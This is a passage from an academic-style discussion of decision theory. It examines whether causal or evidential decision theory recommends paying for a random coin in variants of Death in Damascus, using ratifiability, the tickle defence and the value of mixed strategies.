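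The same distinction applies to Random Coin. Suppose Rhinehart offers you the coin tonight, and you will pick a city tomorrow morning if you refuse. As long as Death can foresee your pick, refusing leads to certain death, and CDT recommends paying up to $500 to avoid it. If Rhinehart instead makes the offer in the morning, as you are about to choose a city, CDT recommends paying nothing.

Gallow doubts that people are confusing the two problems, but mainly objects to treating them so differently. In both problems, you pick only after you have finished deliberating rationally. While you deliberate, the pick is still in the future, and you know that it is more likely than not to lead you to the poison. If this is a reason to avoid a later pick, it seems to be an equally good reason to avoid one that begins as soon as you stop deliberating.

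A follower of Joyce can reply that the options in the first problem are the coin, the left vial and the right vial, and that picking isn't one of them. The vial you will in fact drink from has a 60 percent chance of containing the poison, and the other has a 40 percent chance. Since you don't know which is which, you give each vial an even chance of containing the poison, and both are permissible. On this view, you may pick between the vials, but you should never choose to put yourself in a position where you will pick between them. Gallow finds this advice hard to understand.

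Gallow's objection is persuasive. CDT has a formal reason for treating the two problems differently, because it evaluates a future act as something your choice might cause and a present act as something you are free to perform. But in Random Coin this difference has to justify a change in price from $500 to nothing, even if only a second separates refusing the coin from picking a city, and even though your chance of surviving is the same either way. Joyce's distinction explains how CDT reaches its two answers, but someone who doubts the first answer has little reason to be reassured by the second.

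### Two penalty kicks

Another explanation, from Lu, is that people want to buy the coin because they misjudge when Death makes his prediction. Suppose you are about to take a penalty against a goalkeeper who has saved 99 percent of the penalties he has faced. He watches your muscles and face to work out which way you will kick. Your coach gives you a gadget that delivers an electric shock, which randomizes the direction of your kick without weakening it but leaves a small scar. You should use it at the moment you kick, as CDT recommends, because the goalkeeper has not yet made his prediction and the gadget deprives him of the information he needs.

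In Lu's second version, the goalkeeper is just as successful, but he makes his prediction when you step onto the pitch and keeps his eyes closed until he dives. Lu thinks using the gadget would now only give you a scar, because the goalkeeper has already decided which way to dive. On this view, Random Coin resembles the second penalty, and people want to buy the coin because they imagine they are facing the first.

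The two penalties show that CDT is sensitive to timing and does not always rule out paying to be unpredictable. It is less clear that you should leave the gadget alone in the second case. If the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of penalties even with his eyes closed, people who kick without the gadget score once in a hundred attempts, while people who use it score half the time. This is easy to forget because nobody expects a goalkeeper to save anything with his eyes closed. If you tacitly assume that he has become worse at predicting, the gadget is a waste.

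Lu expects the objection that such a goalkeeper is impossible, and replies that Death is no more believable. But if you cannot take the goalkeeper's record seriously, your intuition about the gadget is no evidence about what to do when a predictor is accurate. If you can take it seriously, you will probably want the gadget for the same reason you wanted the coin. Levinstein and Soares certainly would. They don't think buying the coin interferes with Death's prediction, and they say explicitly that it leaves you better off even after he has made it.

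### Other versions of causal decision theory

Levinstein and Soares leave room for a version of CDT that recommends the coin. It would have to do more than change how deliberation works, because on any definite credence about Death's location, one of the cities has a higher expected value than the coin. One possibility is to change how the theory treats risk. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* examines Joyce's kind of deliberation combined with Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which allows you to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Risk aversion could justify taking Spencer's envelope, since a certain $40 may be preferable to an even chance of $100. But it would not justify buying Rhinehart's coin, which at equilibrium is just as risky as choosing a city and costs a dollar more. A buyer expects 999 or −1 with equal probability, and someone who chooses a city expects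 1,000 or 0 with equal probability.

A more promising change would be to drop the assumption that you have a definite credence about where Death is. If you could leave this entirely open and judged each option by its lowest possible expected value, each city would score 0 and the coin 499. You would then buy the coin while still treating Death's location as fixed. However, this rule is extremely cautious, and a causal decision theorist would need an independent reason to adopt it.

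Some versions of CDT might escape Random Coin, so Levinstein and Soares offer another case, Death on Olympus, to cover them. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth $1,000, and if you die on Olympus you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501. Climbing is worth $500 if Death is on Olympus and −$1 if he is not. Each city is worth $0 if Death is there and $1,000 if he isn't, so each city beats Olympus wherever Death is. Every standard version of CDT rules out the climb, and its followers die in one of the cities with nothing. EDT and FDT recommend climbing, which gets you $500. The only exception Levinstein and Soares know of is an unusual version of CDT that Spohn proposed in 2012, which also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Death on Olympus applies to more versions of CDT than Random Coin does, but it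 also lets causal decision theorists return to their argument from Newcomb's problem, that you should never choose an option that is worse whatever the predictor has done.

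## Ratifiability and the value of being unpredictable

### Second thoughts about buying

Suppose you have decided to buy the coin. Going to either city is free, and Death has not forecast that you will choose one of them yourself, so you may wonder whether to save the dollar and just pick a city. An option is ratifiable if, once you have decided on it, no other option then looks better. Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, introduced the idea in the second edition (1983). His slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." He hoped that limiting EDT to ratifiable options would make it agree with CDT on problems like Newcomb's without adding causal notions to the theory.

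Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, makes the test precise by separating a decision from the act that normally follows it. The value of an act *b*, given a decision to do *a*, is

EU(*b* | decide *a*) = Σ P(*s* | *b* and decide *a*) × u(*b*, *s*)

An option *a* is ratifiable if EU(*a* | decide *a*) is at least as high as EU(*b* | decide *a*) for every alternative *b*. This definition requires a small chance that you will not do what you decide, since otherwise the credences used to evaluate the alternatives are undefined.

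In Random Coin, the result depends on what Death's forecast matches in the rare cases where you decide on one thing and do another. Suppose it matches your decision, and let *q* be your credence that he waits in Damascus if you decide to buy. The values are then:

| You have decided to | Stay | Go to Aleppo | Buy the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1,000 | 499 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 499 |
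| Buy the coin | 1,000(1 − *q*) | 1,000*q* | 499 |

No option is ratifiable. If you have decided on a city, Death is there, and you would do far better in the other one. If you have decided to buy the coin, it is worth 499, but under CDT at least one city is always worth 500 or more. A free coin would be ratifiable only if you thought Death was equally likely to be in either city. It would be worth 500, but if you thought there was a 60 percent chance that Death was in Damascus, going to Aleppo would be worth 600.

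Now suppose the forecast matches what you actually do, whatever you have decided. Death is then in Damascus if you stay there without the coin, and in Aleppo if you go there without it. In every row, each city is worth 0 and the coin 499, so buying the coin is the only ratifiable option.

Jeffrey gave up his proposal because of a similar complication. He had applied it to two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess and see their own choice as a strong clue to the other's. He thought the test should favor confessing. Bas van Fraassen suggested that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision might also stop the other. Each prisoner's act would then be evidence about the other's even after she knew her own decision, and the test would no longer favor confessing. Sobel finds this hard to imagine, because only accidents such as a stroke could come between a decision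 and an act, and these would not usually strike both prisoners at once. Such a link between acts is easier to imagine with Death, since a perfect predictor would foresee the stroke too. Levinstein and Soares also say that Death predicts "where you'll end up" if you don't buy the coin, which suggests that his forecast matches your act.

Even if Death's prediction matches your decision, you could not use this to save the dollar. Jeffrey's test concerns final decisions, so changing your mind doesn't count as failing to carry one out. If you decide to buy the coin, then change your mind and go to Aleppo, your final decision was to go to Aleppo, and Death foresaw it. You would benefit only if you still meant to buy the coin and reached Aleppo without it by accident.

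An EDT limited to ratifiable options therefore recommends the coin if Death's forecast matches your act, and recommends nothing if it matches your decision. Plain EDT recommends the coin in both cases, because people nearly always do what they decide to do, which makes choosing a city nearly conclusive evidence that Death is there. The difference matters to an evidentialist who is drawn to the restriction for other reasons. Isaacs and Levinstein conceded that the restriction would plausibly stop EDT from recommending that their prisoner, John, tamper with his light. But it might also stop EDT from recommending the coin.

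Causal decision theorists have also used ratifiability. According to *Back to ratificationism?*, adding it to CDT was a popular response to unstable problems in the early 1980s. In the causal version of the test, you work out where Death would probably be if you chose an act, and hold that fixed while you compare the alternatives. This gives the values in the table above, so nothing in Random Coin is ratifiable. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, limits rational choice to ratifiable options and accepts that CDT recommends nothing when there are none. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, suggests that someone who foresees this may as well ignore ratifiability and do whatever has the highest expected utility at the moment, which for a follower of CDT is always going to one of the cities.

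### Knowing your own inclinations

Ellery Eells defended EDT in another way, known as the tickle defence. He argued that if you know yourself well enough, your act may give you no new evidence about a prediction. Suppose you felt a tickle in your little finger exactly when the predictor in Newcomb's problem had filled the closed box. Once you knew whether you had the tickle, your choice would give you no further evidence about the box, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

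Predictors don't usually provide tickles, but Eells thought that a rational agent always has a substitute. Huttegger (2023) sets out the argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Something about you must both influence your choice and allow the predictor to forecast it. If you are rational, it can influence your choice only through your beliefs and desires. So if you know your beliefs and desires, your choice gives you no further information about the forecast.

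If the tickle defence worked in Random Coin, it would reverse EDT's verdict. Your credence that Death is in Damascus would be the same whichever city you chose, as it is under CDT, so one of the cities would be worth at least 500. Evidentialists who want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem may welcome the defence, but it would undermine their case for buying the coin. To change the verdict, it would have to remove almost all the evidence that your choice gives you about where Death is, because the coin is still worth $1 if choosing either city leaves you more than 50.1 percent confident that Death is there.

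There is good reason to think it fails here. If you are torn between the cities, knowing your beliefs and desires tells you only that you are torn. Death also knows which city you will choose, so when you find yourself on the road to Aleppo, you learn something new about where he is. Huttegger accepts a limit of this kind, and says that EDT and CDT still conflict when someone "expects not to be fully effective as an agent." *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* makes a similar point about van Fraassen's prisoners. Their slips do not come only from their beliefs, desires and deliberation, so knowing them cannot remove the correlation.

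Even when self-knowledge removes the correlation, EDT and CDT may disagree. Sobel imagines wanting popcorn at a cinema while being nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You believe that the cinema flashes an imperceptible signal on the screen if and only if there is popcorn, and that you almost certainly won't go for some unless the signal influences you. Going is therefore strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends it. As you become surer that you will go, you also become surer that there is popcorn. By the time your act gives you no further evidence, you are convinced that there is some, although you began with good reason to think there was none. CDT would have recommended staying in your seat. This can't happen in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better whatever you end up believing about the closed one.

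Khan found a related difficulty in Huttegger's version of the tickle defence. In Huttegger's model, as you deliberate, you become more inclined toward whichever act looks better, and your act gradually becomes weaker evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem, you end up taking both boxes regardless of how these two processes interact.

Khan applied the model to Death in Damascus without a coin, valuing survival at 10 and subtracting 1 for fleeing. Let *x* be your credence that Death is in Aleppo given that you stay, and *y* your credence that he is there given that you flee. Staying is worth 10*x* and fleeing is worth 9 − 10*y*, so you are indifferent when *x* + *y* = 0.9. Khan thinks it most plausible that *x* and *y* move toward each other by equal amounts, which keeps their sum constant. If the sum is above 0.9, you end up certain that you will stay. If it is below 0.9, you end up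 certain that you will flee, and if it is exactly 0.9, you end up as inclined to flee as you were at the start.

A follower of CDT who deliberates as Joyce describes ends up slightly less than half sure that she will flee, however sure she was at the start. EDT would give the same result only if *x* and *y* changed in some less natural way and at exactly the right rate. Khan concludes that the tickle defence has not reconciled the two theories in unstable problems.

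In Random Coin, going to Aleppo is free, so you are indifferent between the cities when *x* + *y* = 1. You start there if you think Death is equally good at predicting both choices. If you then deliberated until your choice gave you no evidence about where Death is, you would value each city at 500 and refuse the coin, even though you had learned nothing about his location.

### What a coin is normally worth

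A mixed act lets a chance process with set probabilities choose among the plain options. Its value is normally a weighted average of the values of those options, so it can't be better than the best of them. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, illustrates this with a traveler choosing between a quick trip with a tight connection and a slower, safer one. If she thinks one trip is better, tossing a coin only gives her a chance of getting the worse one. If she thinks they are equally good, she may toss a coin, but she has no reason to pay for it.

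CDT follows this rule in Random Coin. The average value of the two cities is always 500, and the fee reduces the value of the coin to 499. If EDT followed the rule, the coin would be worth −1, the average of 0 and 0, minus the fee. The rule fails for EDT because it assumes that each state has the same probability whichever option you take. If you choose to stay in Damascus, Death is certain to be there, but if the coin sends you to Damascus, he may be in Aleppo.

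The rule holds again with a pseudo-random coin. Death is waiting wherever the coin sends you, so mixing two options worth 0 gives you a third option worth 0.

A truly random coin can be worth something even if it is biased, but less than a fair one if Death knows the bias and waits in the likelier city. Your chance of living is then the probability that the coin sends you to the other city. Before the fee, its value is:

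| Chance that the coin sends you to the likelier city | Value of the coin |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 |

Harper makes the same assumption about Death and treats the original problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Your best strategy is to give each city a probability of one half. This is still true if staying in Damascus has a small advantage, such as a chance to visit your mother, because favoring Damascus even slightly would bring Death there.

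Zollman points out that the coin is valuable because someone else can't predict it, and that your own uncertainty about what you will do is a side effect. You would do just as well if you could go to Aleppo for certain without Death being able to predict it. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed in 1949 that a player in a simplified poker game can be unpredictable without randomizing. She can let her cards determine when she bluffs, because her opponent can't see them. In Random Coin you have no hidden cards, so you need a process whose outcome Death can't predict.

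You might still regret using the coin once you have seen how it landed. Zollman notes that if the predictor could foresee what you would do after seeing the result, you would want to toss another coin. Death cannot foresee this in Random Coin, so the result is no evidence of where he is. If you think he is equally likely to be in either city, you have no reason to go against the result. But if you thought he usually waited in Damascus for people who buy the coin, you would be tempted to ignore the result if it was Damascus.

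### Becoming your own coin

You may not need to buy a coin if you are already unpredictable. A follower of CDT who deliberates about Death in Damascus ends up equally inclined toward both cities. Harper says that such a person has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device." If he then has to act, or acts on a whim, he has an objective chance of one half of going to each city. Harper assumes that Death cannot predict the outcome of any chance device, whether a coin or a person. On this assumption, the undecided agent is already as unpredictable as Rhinehart's coin would make him.

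Levinstein and Soares exclude this possibility by making Death a perfect predictor of anyone who does not buy. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz compares their combination with the other three. If survival is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, the average payoffs in his comparison are:

| Can Death foresee the coin? | Can he foresee how indecision ends? | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 500 | 499 |
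| Yes | No | 500 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 499 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in two of the four combinations and EDT in one, so Schwarz thinks Ahmed's choice of case favors EDT. But the figures depend on the assumption that an evidentialist cannot choose to remain undecided. If she could, and Death could not foresee the outcome, EDT would assign indecision a value of 500 and recommend it over both the coin and the cities. The first two rows therefore don't show that EDT is wrong about the value of being unpredictable.

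The figure of 0 for CDT in the Random Coin row depends on its followers ending up torn between the cities. Schwarz doubts that they should. Skyrms's rules move you toward any option that looks better than your present state of indecision. That state is normally worth the average of the options you are torn between, which here is 500. But if Death can foresee how your indecision will end, being torn between the cities means that you will die, so the state is worth 0. Each city still looks worth 500 and the coin 499, all better than remaining torn, so being torn is not an equilibrium.

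No other option is ratifiable either. If you have any inclination to go to Aleppo without the coin, staying in Damascus looks better than your present state, and if you have any inclination to stay, going to Aleppo looks better. If you are certain that you will buy the coin, and Death is equally likely to be in either city, going straight to one of them looks $1 better than buying. On this account, CDT does not endorse any choice or any state of indecision.

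Schwarz, who favors CDT, finds this a little awkward but also intuitively appealing. To support it, he imagines that you lose your arms if you use the coin, rather than pay a small fee. EDT can still recommend using the coin, since even a life without arms may be worth much more to you than certain death. But if you are fairly sure that you will use the coin, Death's location doesn't depend on a forecast that you will choose one city or the other, and going straight to Aleppo seems to offer a fair chance of living with your arms intact. Schwarz suggests that people favor the coin because they assume that some option must be rational and can see that neither city is. If no option is rational, the problems with choosing either city are not an argument for the coin.

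The example vividly shows how much EDT would have you give up, but going to Aleppo is appealing only if you hold Death's location fixed when you change your plan. If you did go there without the coin, Death would have foreseen it. An evidentialist will therefore say that keeping your arms this way is not a real possibility, as she did about saving the dollar.

Schwarz also considers how CDT could handle cases with no equilibrium. It could recommend no option, or it could rank the available states of mind by how well you can expect to do in each. Being decided on a city is worth 0 because Death will be there. Being torn between the two cities is also worth 0, while being decided on the coin is worth 499. With this extra rule, a causal decision theorist would buy the coin, although once she had decided to, she would still think that going straight to a city would have been slightly better.

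### Could Death foresee a whim?

Lu questions whether Death could predict what you will do if deliberation leaves you undecided, and considers two ways he might do it. Death might fit statistical models to your past behavior, but an appointment with Death is unlike anything you have done before. If you had been through it many times and survived, you would have good evidence that he is bad at predicting you. Alternatively, Death might simulate your deliberation, starting from the same beliefs and desires. He would then learn that you end up evenly torn, but Lu argues that he could not learn which city you will go to, since what you do next looks random even to you.

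But something can look random to you without being random. A whim may have causes in your brain that you can't observe, and a simulation that included them could predict it. The whim would then be like a pseudo-random coin. Lu grants that there may be other explanations of Death's power, and argues only that the two most intuitive ones fail.

The doubt also applies only to people who become undecided. Death could predict an evidentialist who buys the coin at once, or someone who always flees from danger, by simulating their reasoning. If he could not predict an undecided follower of CDT, she would have an even chance of surviving without paying for the coin, as in Harper's version. But if she had strong evidence that he could foresee even her whims, she could not dismiss that evidence just because she cannot foresee them herself.
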